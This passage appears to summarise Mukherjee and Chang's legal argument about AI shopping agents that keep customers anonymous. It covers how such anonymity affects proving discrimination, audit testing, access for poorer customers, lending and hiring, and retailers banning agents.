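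They argue that anonymity would also remove the evidence needed to prove discrimination. A customer who sues for disparate treatment normally has to show that the shop treated someone outside her group better, and a disparate-impact claim requires figures for each group. If the shop sees only agents, it has no such records. Courts also dismiss complaints that don't allege specific facts, so her case would end before she could demand the shop's data.

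If the anonymity were perfect, this would matter less than it seems, because the shop could not have discriminated. The danger is a leak that lets the shop discriminate but leaves no record of its customers' race. Even then, investigators could test for discrimination without knowing any real customer's race. They could send agents to place identical orders for lockers in different neighbourhoods and compare the prices, much as Agan and Starr compared callbacks for invented applicants.

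Mukherjee and Chang also worry about people who can't afford a good agent. If wealthier customers become anonymous first, shops will keep profiling everyone else. They suggest that governments could provide agents free or subsidise them, as they do with internet access in public libraries. To deal with fraud, agent companies could keep records and release them only on a judge's order. Programmes meant to help minority businesses would lose the information they need, unless people could prove their eligibility some other way.

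Anonymity works much better for buying a book than for getting a loan or a job. A bank has to know whom to pursue if a borrower doesn't repay, and an employer has to know who will turn up for work. If they learned nothing else about applicants beforehand, they would have to treat everyone as average or turn everyone away. People with good records would then have a reason to reveal them, and the bank might take other applicants' silence as a bad sign.

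Shops might also ban agents, because customer profiles are valuable to them. US law generally allows this. Mukherjee and Chang compare such bans to the laws that once made free Black Americans carry papers proving their status. The comparison is strained, since a customer can usually shop elsewhere and won't go to jail for refusing to identify herself. But if every large retailer banned agents, she would have little choice but to identify herself. A law could let shops demand a customer's identity only when the sale requires it, such as to check the age of someone buying alcohol.
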